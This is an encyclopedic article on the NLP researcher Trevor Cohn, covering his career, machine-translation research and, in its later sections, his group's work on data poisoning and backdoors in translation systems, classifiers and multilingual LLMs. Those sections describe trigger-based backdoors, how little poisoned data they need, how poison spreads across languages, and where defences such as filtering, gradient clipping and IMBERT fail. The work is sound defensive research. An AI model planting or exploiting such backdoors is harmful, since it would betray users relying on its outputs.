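# Trevor Cohn: career and research in machine translation, language model security and fairness

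## Career: Melbourne, Edinburgh, Sheffield, Melbourne again and Google

Trevor Cohn is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing (NLP), which uses computers to analyse, translate and produce human language. He is a professor at the University of Melbourne, where he also studied, and has worked for Google while holding the professorship. *Trevor Cohn*, a short profile by the German cultural institute Goethe-Institut, lists his main interests as translation, multilingual methods and tools for languages with little data.

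On his own website, Cohn describes his core interest more technically, as probabilistic machine learning, in which programs learn from data and assign a probability to each possible answer instead of committing to one. He singles out problems with uncertain or partly missing data, and problems of "structured prediction", where the answer has many connected parts rather than a single label, such as the words of a translated sentence or the branches of a grammatical tree.

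The ACL Anthology, the online archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), has a note on its page *Trevor Cohn* distinguishing him from Trevor Cohen of the University of Washington.

### The field in brief

Machine translation is automatic translation between human languages. The systems traditionally learn from a parallel corpus, a collection of example sentences paired with their translations. The proceedings of the European Parliament, which exist in many languages, are a classic source.

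Until the mid-2010s most machine translation systems were statistical. The program first worked out which words and phrases corresponded in each sentence pair, although the data did not mark this. It then used the resulting counts to estimate how likely one phrase was to translate another. To translate a new sentence *s*, it searched for the translation *t* with the highest score, which in the textbook version is P(*s* | *t*) × P(*t*). The first factor comes from the parallel corpus and favours faithful translations, while the second comes from ordinary text in the target language and favours fluent ones.

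Neural systems then replaced this assembly of parts with a single neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network takes in the source sentence and produces the translation one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and each piece of output depends on the source and the translation so far. Training still requires parallel text, because it adjusts the numbers until the network gives high probability to the human translations in the corpus.

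A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Most of that text is not paired with a translation, but LLMs can still translate on request, and users can specify the audience or tone. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) argue that machine translation research long neglected audience and intent because, for decades, researchers trained systems on parallel corpora and scored each output against one "correct" reference translation.

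All these methods do worse on low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few translations for a system to learn from. A widely spoken language can still be low-resource. Javanese has tens of millions of speakers but the fewest resources of the five languages that Merx and colleagues examined most closely.

Much of NLP produces no text. A classifier, such as a spam filter, is a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. Cohn co-wrote *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a security paper that uses classifiers to mark a sentence as positive or negative, or to sort a news item into world affairs, sport, business or science and technology. His research on fairness also involves classifiers of this kind.

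### Degrees and the first posts in Britain

Cohn earned bachelor's degrees in software engineering and commerce, then a PhD in engineering, all at the University of Melbourne, according to AIMedTech's undated biography, *Professor Trevor Cohn*. The university's *Prof Trevor Cohn* page lists the same education only as a bachelor's degree, a bachelor's degree with honours and a doctorate, without years.

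The earliest paper on Trevor Cohn's page in dblp, a bibliographic database, is one he wrote alone in 2003 about how to score programs that decide which meaning of a word is in use. The page also lists his 2007 thesis, *Scaling conditional random fields for natural language processing*. A conditional random field is a statistical model that labels all the words of a sentence together, so that each label can influence its neighbours. Cohn wanted to make such models practical for larger tasks. Neither dblp nor the two biographical pages list his supervisor.

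He had connections to Edinburgh before he finished his thesis. *Scaling Conditional Random Fields Using Error-Correcting Codes* (Cohn, Smith and Osborne, 2005) gives his address as Melbourne's department of computer science and software engineering and lists both co-authors at the University of Edinburgh. Edinburgh's *Trevor Cohn* page, part of the informatics school's report series, lists that paper and one other, both from June 2005. He probably wasn't employed there yet, since the paper gives a Melbourne address for him and his Edinburgh co-authors are enough to explain why the reports are in the series.

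The Edinburgh job came at some later or overlapping point. The AIMedTech biography says Cohn was a research fellow there before his time at Sheffield, but gives no start or end date for either post. For 2007 to 2009, dblp lists several papers with Mirella Lapata and others with Miles Osborne, his Edinburgh co-author in 2005. These papers fit the order in the biography but don't show when he was employed at Edinburgh.

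In *Research Position in Machine Translation and Machine Learning*, posted to a mailing list on 9 May 2011, Cohn (2011) advertised for a research associate to join the University of Sheffield's NLP group for 18 months, until 30 November 2012. The EPSRC, Britain's research council for engineering and the physical sciences, and the European Union's Seventh Framework Programme jointly funded the position. Applicants were to contact Cohn or Robert Gaizauskas, a Sheffield professor, and the successful candidate would work with the principal investigators' doctoral students. So by then Cohn was jointly leading a funded project rather than working in a junior research post, although the notice gives him no title except "Dr."

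The advertisement also gives a good idea of what he thought was wrong with translation systems at the time. It lists two weaknesses: languages and subject areas with limited parallel data, and pairs of languages with very different structures. The project was to address both with Bayesian non-parametric methods, which are statistical models whose complexity can grow with the data instead of being fixed in advance. Improving translation for low-resource languages was thus an explicit aim of his work years before neural translation became dominant.

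Cohn's University of Melbourne page also lists a postgraduate certificate from Sheffield, without a subject or year.

### Return to Melbourne

Neither biographical page gives a date for his departure from Sheffield or his return to Australia, but he was back by the end of 2015. The proceedings of that December's Australasian Language Technology Association workshop, ALTA (2015), list him as a committee member affiliated with the University of Melbourne, and the programme includes his talk on "unlimited order" language modelling on the first morning. This is the first firm date that places him back in Melbourne, more than four years after the Sheffield advertisement.

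His promotion to professor is just as hard to date. The AIMedTech biography, which mentions a 2016 prize and an upcoming 2018 conference, already calls him a professor. He was therefore promoted by 2018 at the latest, unless someone later updated the title and left the rest of the text alone. In December 2026 the University of Melbourne listed him as a professor in its School of Computing and Information Systems.

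Cohn was one of the joint organisers of ACL 2018, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and one of the main conferences in the field, which was held in Melbourne. The biography does not specify his share of the work. The publication list he keeps on his university site includes seven papers from the meeting, on subjects from neural translation to sonnet generation.

### The post at Google

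The evidence for his move to Google comes from the affiliations on his papers. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, February 2023) lists only the University of Melbourne beside his name. The version of the security paper by He and colleagues for the 2023 conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP) also gives Melbourne and a Melbourne email address, but a footnote to his name says "Now at Google DeepMind", which is Google's main AI laboratory. Authors usually add such a footnote when they have taken a new post between doing the work and publishing it.

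The footnote shows that he was at Google DeepMind in 2023, when the authors prepared that version, but the year he joined is undocumented. The February paper does not prove that he joined later, because authors sometimes leave out a second affiliation unrelated to the work. The university's page does not mention Google.

Cohn still had a Melbourne affiliation after he joined Google, although the word "now" in the footnote suggests a clean change of employer. *Don't Throw Away Data* (Wang, Briakou and colleagues, July 2024), a translation paper, lists him under both the University of Melbourne and Google. He is the only one of its six authors with two affiliations. Jun Wang is listed under Melbourne and the other four under Google. The University of Melbourne page also has a research grant dated 2023, for small language models with an explicit memory, so his university research did not stop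 in the year of the footnote.

He therefore held both posts at once, at least in mid-2024. The papers do not show how he divided his time between them or what his title at Google was. It is also unclear whether the arrangement continues. In June 2026 Merx and colleagues gave Melbourne as the sole affiliation of all three authors, which might mean that he had left Google or only that the study was a Melbourne project.

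### Prizes, editing and output

The University of Melbourne page lists four honours, under a heading that covers only the latest ones:

| Year | Honour | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Ted Nelson Award, ACM Hypertext conference | "Where's @Wally", on locating social media users through their social ties |
| 2013 | Second place, best paper award, CICLing conference | Not named |
| 2016 | Best short paper, EMNLP | "Learning a Lexicon and Translation Model from Phoneme Lattices" |
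| 2020 | Honourable mention, best paper award, ACL | "Tangled up in BLEU", on how researchers evaluate measures of translation quality |

These prizes are for individual papers, and Cohn shared them. He is not the first author of any of the three papers that the university names. That position, which in this field normally goes to whoever did most of the work, went to Dominic Rout in 2013, Oliver Adams in 2016 and Nitika Mathur in 2020. The unnamed CICLing paper is probably one on recognising names in text, written with Ziqi Zhang and Fabio Ciravegna. It is the only paper from that conference in 2013 on Cohn's own list.

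Cohn has also edited conference volumes. In 2012 he, Phil Blunsom and João Graça edited the *Proceedings of the NAACL-HLT Workshop on the Induction of Linguistic Structure*, which was about programs that discover grammar without being shown it. He took on a much larger job in 2020, when EMNLP was held online from 16 to 20 November. dblp lists Cohn, Bonnie Webber, Yulan He and Yang Liu as editors of the main proceedings, and Cohn, He and Liu as editors of the companion volume, *Findings*.

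The University of Melbourne page listed 259 scholarly works and 22 projects for Cohn in December 2026. Other counts differ, mostly because databases include different kinds of work. In August 2024, dblp listed 189 conference papers, 15 journal articles, and 96 preprints and similar items, many of them early versions of the same conference papers. The CSAuthors page *Trevor Cohn* lists at least 240 papers from 2003 to 2024, including some that appear both as a preprint and in final form. The small number of journal articles is normal for computer science, where researchers publish their main results at conferences.

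Cohn has published many papers in recent years. dblp lists 19 conference papers for 2023 alone, nearly all written with students or colleagues. His projects also extend beyond translation. Three of the projects highlighted on the University of Melbourne page date from 2018: one on extracting chemical and pharmaceutical knowledge from text, and two grants for a national training centre in computing for medical technologies.

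## Translation research from 2005 to 2026

Before Cohn worked on translation, he worked on a more basic task, labelling the words of a sentence. Neural networks and LLMs have since replaced most of the methods in his earlier papers.

### Conditional random fields

Cohn's thesis was about making conditional random fields (CRFs) practical for larger tasks, such as part-of-speech tagging, which marks each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Neighbouring labels influence each other in a CRF, so the program has to score every possible pair of them at every position. Eight labels make 64 pairs, 45 make 2,025 and 118 make 13,924. The time and memory needed for training therefore grow with the square of the number of labels, and training repeats the calculation over the whole corpus hundreds or thousands of times.

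The time needed to train a CRF grows with the square of the number of labels, so in 2005 Cohn and colleagues replaced one CRF that had many labels with many CRFs that had two each. They gave each label a binary code and trained a separate CRF for each position in the code. Suppose the codes are 00000 for a person, 11100 for a place, 00111 for an organisation and 11011 for any other word. The CRF for the first position only has to separate places and other words (1) from people and organisations (0). To label a new word, the program collects the five answers and picks the label whose code differs from them in the fewest positions. If the answers are 11110, the nearest code is 11100, so the program still chooses "place" even though one CRF was wrong.

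On a standard eight-label test of finding names in news text, the coded version scored 89.69 out of 100 and an ordinary CRF scored 89.78. The savings appeared in part-of-speech tagging, which has 45 labels. Cohn and his co-authors lacked the computing power to train an ordinary CRF on the full corpus, and training on just 10,000 sentences took 208 hours and about 17 gigabytes of memory. Binary CRFs trained on all 45,110 sentences in 25 hours and labelled 96.57% of words correctly, compared with 97.24% for the best tagger of the time.

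That run used the simplest possible code, with one CRF per label, which cannot correct any errors. A 200-digit code that could correct errors took 293 hours and reached 96.03%, though with a cruder way of combining the answers. Splitting the task seems to have mattered more than correcting errors.

In *Efficient Inference in Large Conditional Random Fields*, Cohn (2006) returned to using a single model. He made most pairs of labels share weights and kept individual weights only for the rest, which cut training time on a standard task to a quarter with no loss of accuracy. Neural networks later became the usual method for this kind of labelling, at first often with a CRF as the last layer. As late as 2017, Cohn published a paper with Fei Liu and Timothy Baldwin on CRFs with a neural memory.

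### Learning a translation grammar

Chinese and English often order phrases differently. A grammar-based translation system handles this with rules, such as one that turns the Chinese pattern "Y 的 X" into the English "X of Y". Until the late 2000s, researchers extracted these rules in two stages. One program linked individual words across the two languages, and another derived rules that fitted those links. The linking program usually ignored grammar, so its links often crossed phrase boundaries and produced large, odd rules that were of little use for new sentences.

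At Edinburgh, Cohn and Blunsom (2009), in *A Bayesian Model of Syntax-Directed Tree to String Grammar Induction*, learned the links and the rules together. Their program started from the rules that the two-stage method had found for each sentence pair. It then visited each phrase in each English sentence, listed the Chinese words that the phrase might correspond to, and drew one of these options at random, favouring those that needed more probable rules. It went through the whole corpus in this way 300 times. The probability of a rule *r* was

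(*n*ᵣ + α*P*₀(*r*)) / (*n* + α)

Here *n*ᵣ is the number of times the rule appears in the rest of the corpus, and *n* is the total for all rules that build the same kind of phrase. *P*₀ is a starting probability that falls steeply as rules get larger, and α, which Cohn and Blunsom set to one million, controls its influence. For a rule with a starting probability of one in a hundred million, the numerator is 0.01 if the rule appears nowhere else and 50.01 if it appears in 50 other phrases, which makes it about 5,000 times as likely. Small rules that explain many sentences therefore become common, while large rules remain only if the data strongly support them.

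Training on 300,000 sentence pairs took a week on one processor core. The learned grammar raised the BLEU score from 26.0 to 26.6 on sentences of up to 20 words. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Moses, a widely used phrase-based system with no grammar, scored 26.8 on the same test. Cohn and Blunsom attributed the gap to features missing from their translation program. The clearest change in the grammar was that more of its rules were simple. The number of rules fell only from 1.63 million to 1.62 million, although the abstract describes the new grammars as smaller. Neural systems have since made explicit grammars of this kind unnecessary for translation.

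### Predicting translation quality

Users of machine translation usually have no human translation to compare the output with. Quality estimation is the task of predicting how good a translation is from the source and the output alone. The prediction model learns from human ratings, but one person may give a sentence 4 out of 5 while another gives it 2.

At Sheffield, Cohn and Specia (2013), in *Modelling Annotator Bias with Multi-task Gaussian Processes*, treated these differences as something to learn. A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new item from the values of similar items, and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. In the usual multi-task form, the similarity between two ratings is a product:

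similarity = *B*(rater 1, rater 2) × *k*(sentence 1, sentence 2)

If *B* is 1 for every pair of raters, the model treats them all as the same person. If it is 0 for every pair of different raters, each rater gets a separate model that learns nothing from the others' data. Training can produce values in between, so that a strict rater's scores still help predict a lenient rater's.

Beck, Specia and Cohn (2016), in *Exploring Prediction Uncertainty in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, studied the uncertainty that a Gaussian process outputs along with its prediction. They pointed out that researchers normally judged quality estimation only by its single best guess, although a translator would benefit from knowing how far to trust that guess. An agency could, for example, send sentences with uncertain estimates to a human reviewer. Neural networks have replaced Gaussian processes for most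 of this work, and LLMs can now do it too. In 2026 Cohn's group used an LLM to rate translations without a reference translation.

### Speech without a written form

Most endangered languages have no standard spelling, so a linguist who records one has to write it down as phonemes, the distinct sounds of the language. Transcribing one minute of speech takes a trained linguist about an hour. Having a bilingual speaker translate the recording into a major language is much quicker. *Learning a Lexicon and Translation Model from Phoneme Lattices* (Adams, Neubig and colleagues, 2016) used such translations to correct automatic phoneme recognition.

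A phoneme lattice is a network of possible sounds, each with a probability assigned by a speech recogniser. In the paper's German example, the recogniser assigns a probability of 1 to an initial *h*, then 0.6 to *au* and 0.4 to a long *o*, then 0.6 to *s* and 0.4 to *f*. *Haus* ("house") scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 on sound alone, and *Hof* ("yard") scores 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But the English translation has "yard", which corresponds to *Hof* with a probability of 0.9 and to *Haus* with 0.1. Multiplying by these gives 0.144 for *Hof* and 0.036 for *Haus*, so the program corrects its transcription to *Hof*.

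The program has no dictionary, so it has to infer where words begin and end, and what they mean, from the same lattices and translations it is meant to improve. To do this, Adams and his co-authors used nearly the same formula that Cohn and Blunsom had used for grammar rules, but applied it to strings of phonemes, and again resampled the whole analysis many times.

They tested the method on up to nine hours of training speech:

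| Phoneme errors | English speech | Japanese speech |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 22.1% | 24.3% |
| With words learned from the speech only | 17.4% | 21.2% |
| With words learned from speech and translations | 16.9% | 20.1% |

Most of the improvement came from finding recurring words. The translations added half a percentage point for English and about one point for Japanese. Most of the learned dictionary entries were wrong, though they could still help the transcription. For example, English "what" was paired with the Japanese for "time".

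English and Japanese already have good speech recognisers but undocumented languages do not, so the experiment left the main practical problem unsolved. According to Cohn's list, Oliver Adams, Cohn, Graham Neubig and Alexis Michaud moved on to real low-resource languages in 2017 and 2018, and tested a transcription toolkit called Persephone on Na, a language of south-west China. Steven Bird, another co-author of the 2016 paper, came to doubt the general approach. In *Sparse Transcription* (2020), he wrote that extending speech recognition and machine translation to endangered languages, with linguists supplying detailed transcriptions and translations, was "not a good fit with the available data and skills". Researchers now usually start from large neural speech models already trained on untranscribed recordings in many languages.

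### The change to neural translation

By 2016 Cohn was also working on neural translation, most often with Gholamreza Haffari and Vu Hoang. That year the three published a method, with Ekaterina Vylomova, Kaisheng Yao and Chris Dyer, for building some older assumptions about word correspondence into a neural network, for instance that neighbouring words tend to have neighbouring translations. In 2018 Hoang, Haffari and Cohn published a paper with Philipp Koehn on iterative back-translation. In back-translation, one system translates ordinary text from the target language into the source language, and a second system trains on the resulting artificial sentence pairs. The iterative version repeats this in both directions, so each improved system produces better training data for the other. This is useful where real parallel text is scarce.

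His other regular co-authors on translation include Nitika Mathur and Baldwin on evaluation, Zheng Wei Lim and Charles Kemp on how human translators work, and Jun Wang and Benjamin Rubinstein on attacks that poison a system's training data. Vylomova has co-authored papers with him from 2016 through the most recent ones.

### Tangled up in BLEU

Researchers rely on automatic metrics such as BLEU because human judges are slow and expensive. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs an annual competition, tests the metrics by comparing their scores for the competing systems with human scores. It reports the agreement as a Pearson correlation, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 means no linear relationship. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) showed that one or two very bad systems can produce a high correlation almost by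 themselves.

An invented example with five systems shows the effect:

| System | Human score | Metric score | Robust distance from the median human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 31 | −0.7 |
| B | 71 | 29 | 0 |
| C | 72 | 29 | 0.7 |
| D | 73 | 31 | 1.3 |
| E | 50 | 15 | −14.2 |

For systems A to D the correlation is exactly 0, so the metric doesn't help in choosing among them. Including E raises the correlation to 0.98, but only because the metric gives E a low score, and E is obviously terrible even without the metric.

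The last column follows the procedure that Mathur and her co-authors recommend for finding outliers. It starts with the median human score (71) and each system's distance from it (1, 0, 1, 2 and 21). The procedure multiplies the median of those distances, 1, by 1.483. It then divides each system's difference from 71 by the result and drops any system above 2.5 or below −2.5. The usual method, based on the mean and standard deviation, works less well because the outlier distorts both.

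In the 2019 competition, 22 systems translated from English to German, and two were outliers. Without them, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.81. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation directly with the source, fell from 0.92 to −0.01. Removing an outlier can also raise the correlation. On Gujarati to English, most metrics had scored a bad system too highly, and BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 when Mathur and colleagues removed that system. They therefore did not want competitions to report only the correlation without outliers.

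They also checked 1,362 pairs of systems, since researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats an old one. Where BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to 3 points, human judges found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. At 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were still of similar quality. Published papers typically reported gains of 1 or 2 points. The 0.6-point gain that Cohn and Blunsom reported in 2009 would be even weaker evidence by this standard, although the 2019 systems were mostly neural and the figures may not apply exactly to the earlier result.

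Mathur and her co-authors advised researchers to stop using BLEU and to prefer metrics such as chrF, which compares short sequences of characters and so gives partial credit for a word with the wrong ending. They still recommended human evaluation to support any important claim, because over half of each metric's mistakes were common to all five metrics compared. According to its abstract in the ACL Anthology, a 2024 paper by Lim, Vylomova, Cohn and Kemp found that accuracy and fluency rise together across a whole collection of translations but trade off within individual sentences.

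### Tulun and OpenWHO

Cohn's recent translation papers with Raphaël Merx, a Melbourne doctoral student, address practical needs outside research. Maluk Timor, a health organisation in Timor-Leste, translates medical teaching material into Tetun. It had a glossary and past translations, but no practical way to make a translation system use them. In *TULUN*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) built a free web tool to solve this problem. An ordinary translation model first produces a draft. The tool then finds glossary entries that match words in the source and similar sentences among the past translations, and passes them with the draft to an LLM for editing. Users can see which entries the tool supplied and correct them, and the tool requires no model training.

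The team tested Tulun on medical text in Tetun, on disaster-relief material in Bislama, the national language of Vanuatu, and on general text in six other low-resource languages. The scores are for chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words:

| System | Tetun | Bislama | Six languages, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model alone | 35.8 | 15.2 | 38.3 |
| LLM alone, with ten examples | 44.6 | 45.4 | 38.9 |
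| Tulun | 47.9 | 47.9 | 41.1 |

Tulun's headline gains of 17 to 22 points are averages over Tetun and Bislama, measured against translation models that were poor in at least one of the two languages. The model that scored 15.2 often copied the English. Tulun scored 2 to 3 points higher than the LLM alone, which is a fairer measure of what the combination adds. In Rundi, one of the six languages, it scored 1.3 points lower than the translation model because the LLM used glossary entries to change correct words. The usability study was encouraging but had only two participants.

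There was little test material for health translation more broadly. In *OpenWHO*, Merx, Suominen and colleagues (2025) collected 26,824 sentence pairs in more than 20 languages from the World Health Organization's online courses. The courses were behind a login, so LLMs are unlikely to have been trained on the translations. On one hand hygiene course in low-resource languages, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a chrF++ score of 55.3, compared with 50.5 for NLLB-54B, a large conventional translation model.

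Two of the three LLMs tested, DeepSeek-V3 (49.4) and Gemma 3 (48.0), scored below NLLB, although the abstract says that LLMs "consistently outperform" conventional models. The third, Gemini, had almost no advantage when it translated one sentence at a time. It did clearly better than NLLB only when it was given the whole document, and a second metric, MetricX, showed no benefit from the extra context. Gemini made fewer mistranslations than NLLB but left out more, which is worrying in medical instructions. No human judges rated the translations.

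### Translating for an audience

In a 2026 paper, Merx and colleagues studied how LLM translations change when the user states the audience and intent. They took 504 English sentences with notes on their setting, had an LLM turn the notes into short instructions, and corrected the instructions by hand. Several LLMs then translated each sentence into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without its instruction. Another LLM gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for preserving the meaning and one for "adaptedness", or how well the translation suited its purpose.

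Without an instruction, one model translated "I am glad that you agree" into stiff French with the formal *vous*. When told that the sentence was a sarcastic message between friends, it used *tu* and a lighter tone. For models with at least 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), instructions raised adaptedness by 10.2 points on average and the meaning score by 2.6. In one of the larger models, the gain was 16.5 points for conversation but only 2.5 for how-to text. When no instruction was available, the best model could write its own from the surrounding paragraph and recover 80% of the gain in adaptedness.

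When a small model with 4 billion parameters was given instructions, 45.5% of its Javanese outputs were in the wrong language or were not translations, compared with 7.0% without instructions. Further training on a larger model's outputs reduced the rate to 4.0%.

Part of the adaptedness gain reflects information that the baseline translator lacked, because the judging LLM always had the instruction and the baseline never did. The judge and most of the translators were also Google models, although the main findings held for Qwen, a Chinese model family. One native speaker per language checked a sample of the scores. On adaptedness, their correlation with the judge ranged from 0.82 for French to 0.54 for Khmer.

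Adding instructions lowered scores on the older metrics, however. chrF++ fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points, and the neural metric COMET fell in all five languages. Both compare a translation with one fixed reference, and many of the references were rather formal, so a suitably casual translation lost points. This is a weakness of chrF, which Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn had recommended over BLEU six years earlier.

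## Defending language models against poisoned training data

Translation systems and LLMs learn from far more text than anyone can check, much of it from the public web. This makes them vulnerable to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. Cohn's group at Melbourne first measured how vulnerable translation systems were to such attacks, then built defences for translation systems and classifiers.

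Most of this research concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word or a particular phrase. A film-review classifier with a backdoor might classify ordinary reviews correctly but label every review containing the trigger as negative. Standard accuracy tests miss this because their inputs don't contain the trigger.

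The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored model does what the attacker wanted. If the model labels 180 of 200 triggered positive reviews as negative, the rate is 90%. Even a perfect defence rarely brings the rate to zero, since a model without a backdoor also mislabels some of those reviews.

### How exposed the systems were

Xu, Guzmán and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* that attacks on translation systems had success rates above 50% with as little as 0.006% of the training data poisoned. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) found in *Putting words into the system's mouth* that the single-language text used in back-translation was also vulnerable. In *Amazon, Twitter, Facebook Machine Translation Research*, the trade publication Slator quoted their warning that this was "a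 blind-spot in modern NMT" (neural machine translation).

Poisoned data in one language can also affect others. *Backdoor attacks on multilingual machine translation* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that putting less than 0.01% poisoned data into a low-resource language pair produced an average attack success rate of 20% in high-resource pairs. For multilingual LLMs, *TuBA* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024; presented at an ACL conference in 2025) reports success rates above 90% in more than 7 of 12 languages after poisoning data in only one or two.

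### The researchers

Jun Wang was the first author of three of the translation papers. According to his home page, he began his PhD at Melbourne in July 2020 under Cohn, Benjamin Rubinstein and Chang Xu, and later interned at Facebook's AI research group. He still had a student address on the Melbourne group's 2024 papers. Rubinstein, a Melbourne professor, co-wrote all the security papers described here.

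Chang Xu was a research fellow in Melbourne who worked with Cohn and Rubinstein on the weaknesses of NLP systems, according to his home page, *About me*. The page lists no later job.

Xuanli He led the research on classifiers and LLMs. The 2022 translation paper lists him under Melbourne with a Monash University email address, and papers from 2023 on list him at University College London. Qiongkai Xu was at Melbourne in 2023, and by 2024 he was at Macquarie University in Sydney and still had a Melbourne affiliation.

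The industry connection was mainly with Facebook. Francisco Guzmán of Facebook AI co-wrote three of the early papers, and Facebook helped fund one of them. The 2021 paper on single-language text also lists Ahmed El-Kishky at Twitter and Yuqing Tang at Amazon, but according to a footnote in the published version, both did the work while at Facebook AI. Slator's description of the paper as a joint release by Facebook, Twitter and Amazon is therefore misleading.

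### Cleaning translation data

The translation in a poisoned sentence pair often contains text that has no counterpart in the source, and the added text often reads badly. *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2022) used both signs to clean a parallel corpus before training.

Their program first links the words of each sentence pair and lists the short phrases that appear to translate each other. For each frequent phrase pair, it samples the sentences containing that pair, deletes or replaces the translated phrase, and uses a language model to check whether each sentence becomes more fluent. If fluency improves in enough of the sample, the program discards every sentence pair with that phrase pair. This works because deleting planted text tends to improve a sentence instead of damaging it, as deleting a genuine translation usually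 would.

Wang and his co-authors tested the method on German–English and Czech–English data. The table gives average attack success rates before and after filtering:

| Trigger and effect on the translation | German to English | Czech to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense word; adds one word | 46.2% → 27.7% | 91.2% → 0% |
| Nonsense word; adds a phrase | 89.0% → 0% | 55.8% → 36.8% |
| Ordinary word; adds one word | 89.1% → 20.0% | 89.3% → 23.3% |
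| Ordinary word; adds a phrase | 83.0% → 41.3% | 78.3% → 76.3% |
| Replaces a word | 57.9% → 40.5% | 47.0% → 37.0% |

The reduction of up to 89.0 percentage points given in the abstract is the German result for a nonsense word and an added phrase. The best Czech result is slightly better. The averages don't show the large differences between individual attacks. In the German test with an ordinary word and an added phrase, the filter missed two attacks and stopped nearly all the others. Replaced words are harder to catch because the altered sentence can still be fluent.

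Filtering had almost no effect on translation quality, changing BLEU by at most 0.3 points, because the program removed few clean sentences. The method needs a good language model for the target language and reliable word links, both of which are harder to obtain for low-resource languages. This is a serious gap because the 2024 study found that poison in those languages can spread to others.

### Limiting the influence of each example

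Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, left the poison in the data and changed the training instead. Differential privacy is a mathematical standard designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was used. A training procedure *A* meets it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one example and any set *S* of possible models,

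Pr(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × Pr(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + δ

When ε and δ are small, no single example can change the result much, and that includes a poisoned one.

The method alters each training example's gradient, the adjustment that the example would make to the network. If a gradient is longer than a limit *c*, the method shortens it to *c*. With a limit of 0.001, it would divide a gradient of length 0.5 by 500 and leave one of length 0.0005 unchanged. The method then adds random noise. Xu and his co-authors expected poisoned examples to lose more influence than clean ones, because a strong link between a label and an unrelated phrase is surprising and should produce large gradients.

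They ran tests on film reviews (IMDb), encyclopedia entries (DBpedia) and short questions (TREC), with less than 0.5% of each training set poisoned. For one DBpedia classifier, shortening gradients cut attack success from 95.0% to 0.2%, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. On IMDb, noise alone cut attack success against BERT, a widely used language model from Google, from 90.7% to 4.3%, while accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.4%.

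The questions were harder to protect. They average 11 words, compared with 292 for the reviews, so a trigger makes up a much larger share of the text. Using both steps with BERT reduced attack success from 100% to 30.8% but lowered accuracy from 95.8% to 87.4%. Training also took longer, averaging 28.7 passes through the data instead of 8.9 when gradients were shortened.

The attack's success rate depends heavily on the limit. For the DBpedia classifier, the rate was 0.2% with a limit of 0.00001 but 98.8% with a limit ten times higher. (The paper's text gives 0.8% for the higher limit, which does not match its table.) Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the success rate, and so would have trouble choosing the right limit.

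In *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, Oprea and Jagielski (2021) argue that differential privacy is not itself a defence. One difficulty is that the guarantee covers a single example, while attackers use many. For *k* examples, the factor *e*^ε grows to *e*^(*k*ε). If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1 for one example but about 22,000 for 100, the number of poisoned reviews in the IMDb test. The good results therefore probably come more from the shortened gradients and the noise than from the formal guarantee.

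### Removing triggers when the model is in use

Many developers download a finished model and never see its training data. *IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model's own calculations to find triggers in each new input. After the model predicts a label, the program computes how strongly each word affects that prediction. It then removes the three most influential words, since a trigger should be among them.

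This simple version also removes words that matter. Without "tedious", a model can't classify "a sometimes tedious film" as negative. On the film-review dataset SST-2, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points. Cohn and his co-authors then noticed that backdoored models are unusually confident about triggered inputs, which makes the gradients small. The final version removes an influential word only if its gradient is below a cutoff, which reduced the loss of accuracy to one percentage point or less for backdoored models.

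The cutoff made the defence less effective against rare-word triggers. On SST-2, attack success fell from 100% to 60.4% for these triggers and from 100% to 18.9% for an inserted sentence. On AG News, a set of news items in four categories, attack success with the defence was 43.9% for rare words and 2.6% for an inserted sentence. Part of the problem is that the program always considers three words, while an input may contain more or fewer triggers. When the researchers gave it the exact number of triggers, the SST-2 rate for rare words fell to 12.2%.

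IMBERT did almost nothing against triggers that consist of an unusual sentence structure. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, it only reduced the attack's success rate from 95.5% to 94.1%. Cohn and his colleagues blamed the attack, because rewriting a sentence into the required structure often garbles its meaning, so even a clean model would mislabel it. But in their own test, a clean model still labelled 82.2% of the rewritten reviews correctly, so garbling can explain only a small part of the 94.1%. It is a better explanation for OLID, a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets, where the clean model was right only 43.3% of the time.

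### Filtering by correlation

Classifiers often learn shortcuts from spurious correlations. If most sentence pairs with "never" or "nobody" in a training set have the label "contradiction", a model may assign that label whenever those words appear. In a 2023 paper, He and colleagues treated a backdoor as a deliberate spurious correlation, and looked for words whose link to one label was too strong to be natural.

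For each word and label they calculated

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

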